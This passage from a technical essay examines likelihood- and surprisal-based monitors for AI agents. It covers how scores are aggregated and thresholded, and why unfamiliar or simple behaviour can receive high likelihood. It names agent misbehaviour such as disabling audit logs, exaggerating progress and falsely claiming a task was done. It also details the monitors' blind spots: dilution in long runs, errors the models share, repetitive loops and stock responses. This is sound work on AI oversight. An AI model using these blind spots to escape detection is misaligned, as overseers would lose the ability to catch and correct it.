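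The paper is about choosing between models, so applying it to anomaly detection is an inference. The effect of averaging still applies, because one improbable token in a long run hardly changes the mean under any model. The theorem about similar inputs raises another problem. A monitor scores what the agent did, and in the copying task the model that receives $\beta$ assigns high probability to every bit of the wrong answer. If an agent made the same mistake as its reference model, no token would have a high surprisal, so using the maximum instead of the mean would not help. This might happen when the agent and the reference model both ignore a single "not" in a long set of instructions. Language models often respond to single words, so only experiments could show how common this is.

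Another of their experiments suggests that perplexity is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a model to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved copies of it throughout training. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the same lengths used in training, copies with lower log-perplexity tended to score better (the correlation between log-perplexity and score was −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with lower log-perplexity tended to score worse.

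### Maximums and windows

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but a longer run has more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose the threshold is a surprisal that only one ordinary token in 10,000 exceeds. If tokens are independent, the probability that an ordinary run of 5,000 tokens has at least one above the threshold is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{5000} \approx 0.39.$$

So the monitor would flag about 39% of acceptable runs. To flag only 1%, it would need a threshold that about one token in 500,000 exceeds. Surprising tokens often occur in clusters, so fewer runs are affected. If they always came in groups of five, the original threshold would flag about 10% of acceptable runs.

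Setting the threshold from the maximum of each complete approved run is safer because it accounts for the clustering. But a threshold set this way will still flag longer runs more often. If a 50,000-token run behaves like ten 5,000-token runs in a row, a threshold that flags 1% of the shorter runs will flag nearly 10% of the longer ones.

A sliding window is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It takes the highest average surprisal over any fixed number of consecutive tokens. With a window of 100 tokens, the 20 surprising tokens raise the score from 0.50 to 2.00 if they are together, but only to 0.58 if they are far apart. With a window of 1,000 tokens, they raise it only to 0.65 even if they are together. The window length therefore has to suit the length of the misbehaviour, which nobody knows in advance.

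An agent's steps are natural windows because each contains a complete action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares four ways of combining step scores into a run score: the maximum, the mean, the mean of the three highest and the last step alone. Its step scores are standardised distances rather than surprisals, but the problem of combining them is the same. The maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. In arithmetic, a wrong answer mildly disturbed several steps, and the mean of the three highest scores worked better. The maximum worked well on agent tasks, where the run was dominated by a single step in which the agent gave up.

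Misaligned behaviour could follow either pattern. Switching off an audit log takes one step, whereas an agent that slightly exaggerates its progress in every message may never send one that stands out. Trying several rules and reporting whichever catches the most bad runs would make a monitor look better than it is. The same study used the maximum throughout because it had been chosen in advance, even where another rule would have given a better result.

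### Choosing which tokens count

Much of an agent's output is punctuation, formatting and other predictable text, so another approach is to score only some of the tokens. *AgentStop* (2026), a system that saves energy by stopping agents early, keeps the ten least probable tokens from each step. A long step has more tokens to choose from, so its ten are likely to be less probable even if nothing is wrong. The system also records the number of tokens in each step, which should let it allow for this. (Robotics researchers use similar rules, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) takes the maximum or mean surprisal of the tokens that encode a robot's movement.)

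It may also help to score an agent's reasoning and actions separately. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) measured the entropy of the model's predictions in 250 successful and 250 failed runs on programming tasks. Entropy differed between successes and failures in both the reasoning and the actions, but in opposite directions, so pooling all the tokens would tend to cancel the difference.

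The best tokens to score can also depend on the type of error. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) has a separate model assess an agent's tool calls. The likelihood of the call's own tokens worked best when the error was likely to be in the arguments, such as a wrong date or account. When the risk was calling the wrong function, comparing the chosen tool with four similar tools gave an AUROC of 0.681, against 0.592 for a one-token verdict from the model.

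Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, select tokens by their content. A token counts if its probability is at most some limit $\pi_0$, it is not a common function word such as "the", and it is not purely a number. If $I_t$ is the set of tokens that count at step $t$, the surprisal of the step is

$$U_t = \frac{1}{|I_t|}\sum_{j \in I_t} -\ln p(w_{t,j}),$$

where $p(w_{t,j})$ is the probability of the $j$-th token. Suppose a step has nine structural tokens at 0.05 nats and three content tokens at 4 nats. The ordinary mean is 1.04 nats, but $U_t$ is 4.

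The filter biases the score upward because it selects tokens partly for being improbable. Tayebati and colleagues therefore can't be right to describe $U_t$ as an unbiased estimate of the expected surprisal of content tokens. If $\pi_0$ is 0.5, for instance, every step with any content tokens scores at least 0.69 nats. A threshold set on approved runs would account for this bias. The filter also excludes numbers, which is a more serious problem for monitoring, because an agent that refunds 9,000 dollars instead of 90 may differ from an honest one only in a number.

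TRACER combines $U_t$ with three other signals: how closely the agent repeats its earlier messages, how poorly a tool's response matches the call, and how poorly the user's reply matches the agent's message. The risk $r_t$ of a step is the largest of the four after weighting. The score of the run is

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{TM}_k + w \max_t r_t,$$

where $\mathrm{TM}_k$ is the mean of the riskiest fraction $k$ of steps and $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. This lets several moderately risky steps raise the score, while a single very risky step still matters.

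Tayebati and colleagues tested the score on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which both the agent and the user can take actions. Across three models and three types of business, the score's AUROC for predicting failed tasks ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, beating the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.20. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, the score crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the run in 97% of failed runs. That figure doesn't include successful runs, so it doesn't show how often they crossed the threshold too.

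It is unclear how much of this success is due to surprisal, because the published ablations (tests with parts of the system removed) take out all the agent's signals or all the user's, but never surprisal alone. Using the largest signal at each step beat three other ways of combining the signals in all nine comparisons. However, its lead over the next best was only 0.004 to 0.05, and each type of business had 50 to 115 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

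### Weighting surprisal by confidence

Switching off the audit log and picking one of a thousand file names both had a surprisal of 6.91 nats, but only the first was remarkable. Mbuya, Pfoser and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Graph Enhanced Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, build this distinction into the score. They study journeys by road, treating each segment of road as a token. If $s_i$ is the surprisal at position $i$, $H_i$ the entropy of the model's prediction there and $V$ the number of possible tokens, their score is

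$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, s_i, \qquad c_i = 1-\frac{H_i}{\ln V}.$$

The weight $c_i$ is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token equal probability. An unlikely token therefore adds more to the score when the model has concentrated its probability on another token. Let $V$ be 1,000 in the two cases above. Switching off the audit log, where the entropy was 0.90 nats, has a weight of 0.87 and adds 6.0 nats to the score. Choosing any of the thousand file names has a weight of 0 and adds nothing.

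Mbuya and colleagues compared scoring rules on taxi journeys in Porto, using the same trained model throughout. They created anomalies by replacing part of a real journey with a detour, in some cases limiting the detour to 20% of the original length. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the proportion of flagged journeys that are anomalies. A perfect score is 1.

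| Scoring rule | Short detours | Detours of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.682 | 0.770 |
| Sum of surprisals | 0.715 | 0.787 |
| Confidence-weighted sum | 0.756 | 0.825 |

The sum beats perplexity here, probably because a detour usually makes a journey longer, so length is evidence of an anomaly. The weighted score is also a sum, so it has the same advantage. The length of an agent's trajectory depends much more on the task, so a monitor would probably have to divide the weighted sum by the number of tokens or the total weight.

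The weighting may also have little effect on ordinary text. The weight is one minus the entropy divided by its largest possible value, which is 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A choice among seven equally likely words has an entropy of 1.95 nats, so its weight is still 0.83. A low weight can hide misconduct. An agent emailing a customer might have thousands of plausible recipients, so the weight would be low at the address, where an error could send private data to a stranger. The method also requires the model's whole distribution at each position, whereas ordinary surprisal needs only the probability of the token that occurred.

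### Scoring the same text in two contexts

Some text is improbable in any context, and other text only because of what came before it. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, separate the two by scoring a tool's response twice. The first score gives the model only the tool's schema, which specifies the form of a valid response. The second adds the whole history of the run. For a response $x$ with $|x|$ tokens,

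$$S_0 = -\frac{\ln P(x \mid \text{schema})}{|x|}, \qquad S_1 = -\frac{\ln P(x \mid \text{schema and history})}{|x|}, \qquad G = S_1 - S_0.$$

The history normally makes a response easier to predict, so $G$ should be negative. If the response contradicts the history, $G$ should be closer to zero or positive.

For the experiment, Xu and colleagues used retail tasks from τ²-bench and an 8-billion-parameter language model. At one point in each run, they either replaced a customer's order details with an error message or changed the payment identifier or order status to another valid-looking value. They then compared the altered response's scores with those of the original response at the same point.

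| Change to the response | Cases | $S_0$ rose | $G$ rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 | 53 | 45 |
| False payment identifier | 37 | 18 | 30 |
| False order status | 46 | 25 | 26 |

The error messages were less probable than the originals under the schema alone in every case. The false payment identifiers looked normal under the schema but were usually detectable from the history. $G$ rose in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier appeared earlier in the run, and in none of the other six. The false order statuses caused no consistent change, because recognising them often required working out what the shop's policy implied.

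The false statuses could still have serious effects. They changed the model's most likely next action at 15 points in the runs. The new action altered the shop's records in nine of these cases and rechecked the order in none of them. When error messages, which were much easier to detect, changed the model's choice, it usually looked up the information again.

A real monitor would have a harder task than Xu and colleagues, who could compare each altered response with the original. A monitor has only one response and must determine whether its $G$ is unusual. Averaging also dilutes a small change. If a false identifier adds 40 nats to a record of 400 tokens, $S_1$ rises by only 0.1.

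The study scores tool responses, but the same comparison might work for an agent's actions. In Feng and colleagues' example, the assistant falsely claims to have added a task. That claim should be much less probable given the error message than given the assistant's instructions alone, so $G$ should be high. The results for order statuses suggest that the method would be less reliable when recognising a lie takes several steps of reasoning.

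### From a score to a tail probability

These rules produce scores on different scales, so a mean of 0.53 nats is hard to interpret by itself. Hyndman and Frazier use a tail probability, which provides a common scale: $p = \Pr(S \ge s)$, where $S$ is the surprisal of an ordinary observation and $s$ is the observed surprisal. The simplest estimate for a new run is the proportion of approved runs that score at least as high. If 12 of 1,000 do, the estimate is 0.012, and a monitor with a 1% threshold will let the run pass. The same conversion works for a mean, a maximum or any other run score. Converting individual tokens and flagging a run for its most extreme one would bring back the 39% problem.

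Estimating very small probabilities this way takes many runs. Hyndman and Frazier's alternative is to fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the highest scores. If $u$ is the score that a fraction $\beta$ of ordinary observations exceed, the estimate for a score above $u$ is

$$\hat p = \beta\left[1+\xi\,\frac{s-u}{\omega}\right]^{-1/\xi},$$

where the fit determines the scale $\omega$ and the shape $\xi$. When $\xi$ is zero, the expression becomes $\beta e^{-(s-u)/\omega}$. Suppose 10% of approved runs have a mean surprisal above 0.60 and the scale is 0.05. A run with a mean of 0.80 then has a tail probability of 0.0018 if $\xi$ is zero, but 0.0053 if $\xi$ is 0.2. Estimates far into the tail therefore depend heavily on the fitted shape. As a rough minimum, Hyndman and Frazier suggest having 50 observations above $u$, which means 500 approved runs if $\beta$ is 10%.

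Neither estimate requires the reference model's probabilities to be accurate. In one simulation, Hyndman and Frazier drew data from a normal distribution but computed surprisals from a heavier-tailed one. Tail probabilities taken directly from the wrong distribution were far too large, but the estimates based on the observed surprisals were close to the true values. This robustness is useful for language models because the probability they assign to a run of 5,000 tokens is far too small to check against observed frequencies.

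The theory assumes that observations are independent. Runs may not be, for example if a faulty server disrupts every agent that uses it on the same day. Hyndman and Frazier found that high surprisals clustered in two centuries of French death rates, where a surprisal in the top 10% had a 25% chance of being followed by another the next year. Weak dependence like this still allows a good estimate of the tail probability, but the estimate is less precise than the number of observations suggests.

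If a monitor pools different kinds of run, the tail probability is an average over all of them, so a threshold that flags 1% of runs overall might flag 5% of database repairs and almost no routine file searches. The monitor could compare each run only with others of similar length and purpose, but it would need enough approved runs of every kind. With ten kinds of task and a 1% threshold, following the rule of ten observations beyond the threshold for each kind would take 10,000 approved runs instead of 1,000.

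The most important assumption is that the reference model gives the highest surprisals to the least probable observations and ranks them in the right order, even if it misjudges how improbable they are. If it gives a strange run a low surprisal, the tail probability will make that run look ordinary, however many approved runs the monitor has. Hyndman and Frazier suggest computing surprisals under two or more plausible models and checking whether the same observations score highest. This check can't reveal errors the models share, and language models trained on much the same text may share quite a few.

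## Why unfamiliar behaviour can receive high likelihood

The argument's second premise, that behaviour unlike what the reference model learned gets a low likelihood, doesn't always hold. Training raises the probability of the examples and, because probabilities must sum to one, lowers the total probability of everything else. But some unfamiliar things can still end up with a higher likelihood than the examples, and in 2018 researchers working with images found that this happens easily.

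### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then used the models to score photographs of house numbers from SVHN, a set not used in training. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs they were trained on, even though the two sets are easy to tell apart.

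The exact figures come from Glow, a flow model, which turns an image into random noise by reversible steps and can therefore compute the image's density exactly. Results for images are usually given in bits per dimension, which is the surprisal in bits divided by the number of values in the image (3,072 here). New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39, so the surprisal of house numbers was lower by about 2,300 nats per image. Similarly, a Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave 2.96 bits per dimension for new pictures of clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits.

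The whole distribution of scores shifted, so a few outlier images can't explain the averages. The effect also appeared in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image value by value much as a language model predicts text token by token. Stopping training earlier would not have prevented it, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the same reversal.

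The reversal went only one way. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, as expected. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested single-colour images on the model trained on CIFAR-10, the images scored 0.59 bits per dimension, a higher likelihood than the average for any set of real photographs. An image's simplicity seemed to affect its likelihood more than its resemblance to the training data did.

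"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" explains why a model trained on photographs gives higher likelihood to images of house numbers. The pixel values of the house numbers have roughly the same mean as those of the photographs but vary less, so they stay nearer the middle, where the model's density is high. As this explanation predicts, moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. However, the derivation is approximate and covers only a restricted kind of flow model.

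### The most probable sequence is a rare one

A perfectly accurate model can give its highest likelihood to a sequence it would almost never produce. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the reference model assigns heads that probability. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a surprisal of $-100\ln 0.9 = 10.5$ nats. Replacing a head with a tail adds $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats. A typical sequence has about ten tails. With exactly ten, its surprisal is 32.5 nats, which makes it 3.5 billion times less likely than all heads.

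Yet this coin would come up all heads in only about one attempt in 38,000, while 94% of attempts would contain between 5 and 15 tails. This is because only one sequence is all heads, but 17 trillion sequences have exactly ten tails. Each of those sequences is extremely improbable, but together they account for 13% of all attempts.

The *typical set* consists of the sequences whose surprisal per flip is close to the coin's entropy, 0.325 nats. For any fixed margin around that figure, the probability that a sequence falls in the set approaches one as the number of flips grows. All heads has a surprisal of 0.105 nats per flip at any length, so it is never typical when the margin is narrow.

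Continuous data behave similarly. A normal distribution in $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but if each dimension has a variance of one, nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ away from it. In their later paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues imagine such a distribution centred on an all-grey image. That image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it. They suspected that something similar was happening with the house numbers, because Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate images that look like them.

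An agent stuck repeating its most common action can receive a high likelihood, as can a run of all heads from a coin biased towards heads. Suppose that at each step of a long job, approved agents check the job's status with probability 0.9 and otherwise do something useful. An agent that checks the status at all 100 steps produces the most probable run of that length. A monitor that flags the most improbable 1% of runs would flag agents that did 18 or more useful things, but miss this one. TRACER has some protection against this because it scores repetition separately from surprisal.

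### When simpler data score better

The coin is one case of a general condition. Write $p$ for the distribution of familiar data and $u$ for the distribution of unfamiliar data, and suppose for now that the reference model matches $p$ exactly. As with an agent's actions, the average surprisal of unfamiliar data under the model is their entropy plus a KL divergence, which is the average of $\ln\left(u(x)/p(x)\right)$ over unfamiliar data:

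$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim u}\left[-\ln p(x)\right] = H(u) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p).$$

For familiar data the divergence is zero, and the average is just $H(p)$. Unfamiliar data therefore have the higher average log-likelihood whenever

$$H(u) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p) < H(p).$$

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) offered this as an explanation of the results on images. The decomposition was already well known, but people had mostly used it to justify training by maximum likelihood, where the entropy is constant and can be ignored. The entropy is no longer constant when the data change. The condition holds for both discrete and continuous data, so it applies to tokens.

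The table gives the two terms for 100 flips of several coins, all scored by the model of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

| Coin that produced the flips | Entropy | Divergence | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% heads (familiar) | 32.5 | 0 | 32.5 |
| 99% heads | 5.6 | 7.1 | 12.7 |
| Always heads | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 50% heads | 69.3 | 51.1 | 120.4 |

The fair coin gets a low likelihood, as the second premise requires. The other two unfamiliar coins get a higher likelihood than the familiar one because their flips are more predictable. The condition also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. A model of the 99% coin gives that coin's flips an average surprisal of 5.6 nats and gives the 90% coin's flips 47.0 nats, so here the unfamiliar coin gets the lower likelihood.

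A difference between averages may matter little if individual scores vary widely, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem added a lower bound on how often the reversal happens. Let $\mu$ be the amount by which familiar data exceed unfamiliar data in average surprisal, and $\sigma^2$ the sum of the variances of the two surprisals. If $\mu$ is positive, a randomly chosen unfamiliar item has a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen familiar one with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. For the 99% and 90% coins, the bound is 88% and the true probability is over 99%.

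With a real model $q$ that only approximates $p$, the condition becomes

$$H(u) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, q) < H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q),$$

so a poor fit to the familiar data makes the reversal easier. The account agrees with the experiments on images, since photographs of animals and vehicles look far more complex than house numbers, and plain blocks of colour are simpler still. But entropy is very hard to estimate for images, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure it, so nobody can tell from their paper how much of the 2,300 nats it accounts for.

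If an agent's unfamiliar behaviour has at least as much entropy as its approved behaviour, an accurate reference model will give the unfamiliar behaviour a lower likelihood on average, because the divergence between the two distributions is positive. Unfamiliar behaviour that is more predictable than approved behaviour can receive an equal or higher likelihood, and this risk grows with the variety of the approved work.

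### Testing for typicality

The natural remedy is to treat a surprisal that is too low as just as suspicious as one that is too high. In their paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues apply this to a batch of $M$ items. They flag the batch if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s(x_m) - \hat{H}\right| > \epsilon,$$

where $s(x_m)$ is the surprisal of one item and $\hat{H}$ is the mean surprisal of the training data. They choose $\epsilon$ so that about 1% of familiar batches exceed it. In the coin example, all heads is 22 nats below the average, and only about 0.2% of ordinary sequences are that far from it in either direction, so a test with a 1% false positive rate would catch it.

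On images, the test worked well for large batches but poorly for small ones. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged every batch of ten house numbers but only 42% of pairs. With one trained on clothing, it flagged every batch of ten handwritten digits but only 14% of pairs. With varied photographs from ImageNet as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, it flagged 74% of batches of 25 but only 2% of pairs, barely above its false positive rate. An average over many items varies less than a single score, so a shift too small to detect in one image becomes detectable in a batch.

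In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues tried a two-sided test on single images, using models that predict an image one value at a time. The test measured how far each image's likelihood was from the median for familiar images. The results below are AUROCs.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Flag low likelihood | Flag both extremes |
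|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

The two-sided test removes the worst failures. For house numbers against TinyImageNet, it raised the AUROC from 0.05 to 0.93. But it does worse than the simple test for faces against CIFAR-10, because flagging both extremes uses part of the allowed false positive rate on a side that contained no anomalies in that case.

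A monitor could form batches from an agent's recent runs. Suppose approved agents answer one request in a hundred with a stock apology, and an agent starts giving that apology every time. Each run looks ordinary by itself, but 25 such runs in a row would be strange, and a test on the batch would probably detect the change. The test is worse at catching one strange run among 24 ordinary ones, because that run barely moves the average. Batch tests are therefore more useful for detecting that an agent has changed than for deciding which run to stop.

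Some unfamiliar data pass a typicality test even in large batches because their surprisal happens to match the expected value. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, and even a batch of 200 photographs would have passed. The same can happen with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Ten tails followed by ninety heads has a surprisal of 32.5 nats, which is exactly the expected value, so no sequence is more typical by this measure.

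Wang and colleagues designed a test for patterns of this kind. It measures correlations between the errors a model makes when predicting each value from the previous ones. These errors should be uncorrelated on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data errors at fixed distances from one another tend to be correlated because the model has missed some structure. With the same kind of models as in the table, the test had AUROCs of 0.83 for house numbers and 0.97 for faces against CIFAR-10, and 0.85 for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet.

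The method worked about as well when a linear model replaced the neural network, with an AUROC of 0.95 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. If a linear model can use correlations between nearby pixels to tell two sets of images apart, a method can score well on these benchmarks without recognising that the content is unfamiliar.

Language models allow a version of the typicality test for single runs that the image studies did not try. The test subtracts the entropy of the model's prediction from the surprisal of each token and adds up the differences. The total should be near zero if the text is typical of the model. For the agent that checked the job's status a hundred times, the total is −22 nats. But a language model that has just read fifty identical actions will probably predict a fifty-first with near certainty. The entropy would then be almost as low as the surprisal, so the loop would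 pass the test.

### Subtracting complexity

If entropy causes the trouble, another option is to subtract it. Let $r$ be a second, more general model, and score each item by how much more surprising it is to the reference model $q$ than to $r$. The average score for unfamiliar data is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim u}\left[\ln r(x) - \ln q(x)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, r).$$

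The entropy of $u$ appears in both surprisals, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this is why likelihood ratios did better than plain likelihood at detecting OOD data. The likelihood ratio of a fine-tuned model to its base model works the same way, with the base model as $r$.

In a 2019 paper on input complexity, Serrà and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor, such as PNG, as the second model. A compressor produces smaller files for simpler images, so file length acts as a surprisal. An image that has a high likelihood only because it is simple will also compress to a small file, so subtracting the file length from the first model's surprisal removes the advantage.

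Cancelling the entropy of the unfamiliar data works only if the second model also fits that data about as well as it fits the familiar data, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note. In the coin example, suppose the second model is a compressor that can describe a run of identical flips in 5 nats but needs 35 for an ordinary sequence. All heads then scores $10.5-5=5.5$ and an ordinary sequence $32.5-35=-2.5$, so all heads correctly looks unfamiliar. If the second model is a fair coin instead, it gives every sequence a surprisal of 69.3 nats. All heads then scores −58.8 and an ordinary sequence −36.8, so the order is as wrong as before.

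In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the compression method had an AUROC of 0.86 for both house numbers and faces against CIFAR-10. With faces as the familiar data, it reached 1.00 for house numbers and 0.99 for CIFAR-10. But it fell to 0.39, worse than chance, for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet. Both of these datasets consist of photographs of everyday things, and a compressor designed for any image may capture little of the difference between them.

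In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues treated each item as a background plus the meaningful content that makes the familiar data distinctive. To model the background alone, they trained a second model on a copy of the training data with enough random changes to destroy the content. Dividing the original model's likelihood by the background model's should then leave only the content. Unlike using a model trained on a much larger collection, this needs no extra data.

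Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, object that not every image divides neatly into background and content, and that the random changes used to train the background model lack a principled justification. The division may be clearer in an agent's logs, where timestamps, prompts and standard messages recur in every run. But changing tokens at random would break the syntax of commands. The background model would then no longer assign high likelihood to well-formed commands, so subtracting its log-likelihood would remove less than it should.

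### Features that everything shares

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson offered another explanation in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). They argued that flows mostly learn features common to all images, such as how neighbouring pixels relate, rather than what the pictures show. A picture of a house number has edges and smooth areas, just as a picture of a truck does. If these features account for most of the likelihood, an unfamiliar subject has little effect on it.

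Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested the idea by building a model that can learn only local structure. It predicts each pixel from pixels no more than three rows or columns away, so its samples have plausible textures but don't depict anything. They trained this model and a full PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and compared the two. The figures are in bits per dimension, so lower values mean higher likelihood.

| Test images | Full model | Local model |
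|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Celebrity faces | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The local model does nearly as well as the full model, so local texture accounts for most of the likelihood. By also modelling larger structure, the full model gains 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 277 nats per image, but nothing on house numbers. Dividing the full model's likelihood by the local model's leaves roughly the part that depends on this larger structure. Most familiar images scored higher on this ratio than most unfamiliar ones, both for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and for clothing against digits.

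As the neighbourhood grows, the local model approaches the full model and the ratio approaches one for every image. In a test on clothing, a very small neighbourhood also worked poorly, because the model could not learn even the shared textures properly.

Text has shared local features too, such as grammar, file paths and command syntax. A model of approved runs will give high probabilities to most tokens in any well-formed command, and a command that no approved agent has issued may differ from a common one in only a few tokens. A language model restricted to the last few tokens could serve as the local model, leaving a score that depends on the task and the earlier history. Xu and colleagues separated local form from context in much the same way, by scoring each tool response with and without the history of the run.

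### Errors in the model

The typical-set account and the entropy condition can both apply even if the reference model is perfect. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that this is the right way to think about house numbers. They point out that the typical-set account assumes the unfamiliar images lie within the support of the familiar distribution, meaning the set of things it could produce. The biased coin could land heads on every flip, but it is much less clear that the process behind a collection of animal and vehicle images could produce a house number.

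If images of house numbers could not come from the training distribution, a perfect model would give them a density of zero and an infinite surprisal. Real models gave them a nonzero density, so in that case the models must have been wrong about those images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider poor fit the most likely cause of the failures, and accept that it may be part of the problem.

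The agent that keeps checking a job's status can illustrate either view. If approved agents choose each action independently, a hundred checks in a row is possible but very rare, and an accurate model will give it a high likelihood. If every approved agent instead gives up after five checks, the true probability of a hundred in a row is zero, but a model that has learned only that 90% of actions are checks will still give it a high likelihood. A better model would fix the second case but not the first.

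Wang and colleagues argue against attributing the failure to neural networks, because a multivariate normal distribution fitted to CIFAR-10 fails in the same way. Flagging images with low likelihood under this distribution gives an AUROC of 0.02 for house numbers. The failure is therefore not specific to deep learning, but model error could still be the cause, since a normal distribution is a very poor model of photographs.

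One remedy is to train several models and distrust a likelihood when they disagree on it, because training data should constrain the density of familiar items more than that of unfamiliar ones. Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed a score of this sort that combines the likelihood with a measure of the models' uncertainty. Nalisnick and colleagues report that they could not reproduce its performance. The score also misses errors that all the models share, as does Hyndman and Frazier's similar check.

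More training data may not be enough either. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study when any algorithm, likelihood-based or not, can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar data after seeing only familiar examples. They prove that knowing the two kinds never overlap is not enough in general, because infinitely many pairs of distributions remain consistent with the examples, however many there are, and no single rule works for all of these pairs. Detection becomes learnable if some minimum distance separates the two kinds, or if the density of either is sufficiently smooth. They suggest that practical methods succeed because real data often have such properties. It is an open question whether acceptable and unacceptable runs on the same server are separated in this way, since changing one word can make an honest report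 false.

### Densities depend on the units

Le Lan and Dinh raised a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020). As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise it, likelihood-based detection gives different answers for different representations of the same data, even when the density model is perfect.

Consider a robot that moves its arm one metre, at a speed that is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 1 metre per second. The density of the speed is 1.11 throughout that range, so no movement is more anomalous than any other. Now record the duration $t$ instead, which is one divided by the speed. The change-of-variables formula gives

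$$p(t) = p(v)\left|\frac{dv}{dt}\right| = \frac{1.11}{t^2}.$$

When movements are measured by duration instead of speed, one that takes one second has a density of 1.11 and one that takes ten seconds has a density of 0.011. This change adds 4.6 nats to the slow movement's surprisal and makes it look like an anomaly, though the robot has done nothing different. The surprisal changes because a density is a probability per unit, and equal ranges of speed correspond to very unequal ranges of duration.

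This argument doesn't carry over unchanged to tokens, because a discrete action has a probability rather than a probability density. If someone renames the possible actions one for one, each keeps its probability and its surprisal.

A weaker version of the problem remains, because people still decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose an agent deletes a folder with probability 0.6, and there are three equally common ways to write the command. A monitor that records the kind of action gives the deletion a surprisal of 0.51 nats, while one that records the exact text gives it 1.61. The gap widens when there are more ways to write the command. A monitor that records exact text therefore gives relatively low surprisal to an action that can be written in only one way, whatever the action does.

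Likelihood ratios avoid the problem for continuous data. A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, and the factor cancels.

### Confident summaries of the wrong articles

The same reversal occurs with text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles from the xsum dataset. They then gave it other kinds of text to summarise and measured the perplexity of its summaries. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424 for detecting the unfamiliar articles.

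The model was scoring its own summaries here, so the result means that it assigned higher likelihood to its summaries of unfamiliar articles, not that the articles themselves were easier to predict. Given a CNN article, the model often wrote "All images are copyrighted" as the summary, which helps explain the result, because a stock sentence like that is easy to predict and has little to do with the article. Agents scored with their own policy may have the same problem if they fall back on stock responses in unfamiliar situations.

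Perplexity did better on more distant material, with AUROCs of 0.80 for forum discussions and 0.91 for stories from Reddit. It did worse for a model trained to translate from English to French, with AUROCs of 0.34 on text about computing, 0.36 on medical text and 0.39 on legal text. Perplexity was also a poorer guide to quality on less familiar material. Counting low perplexity as good, its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat conversations.

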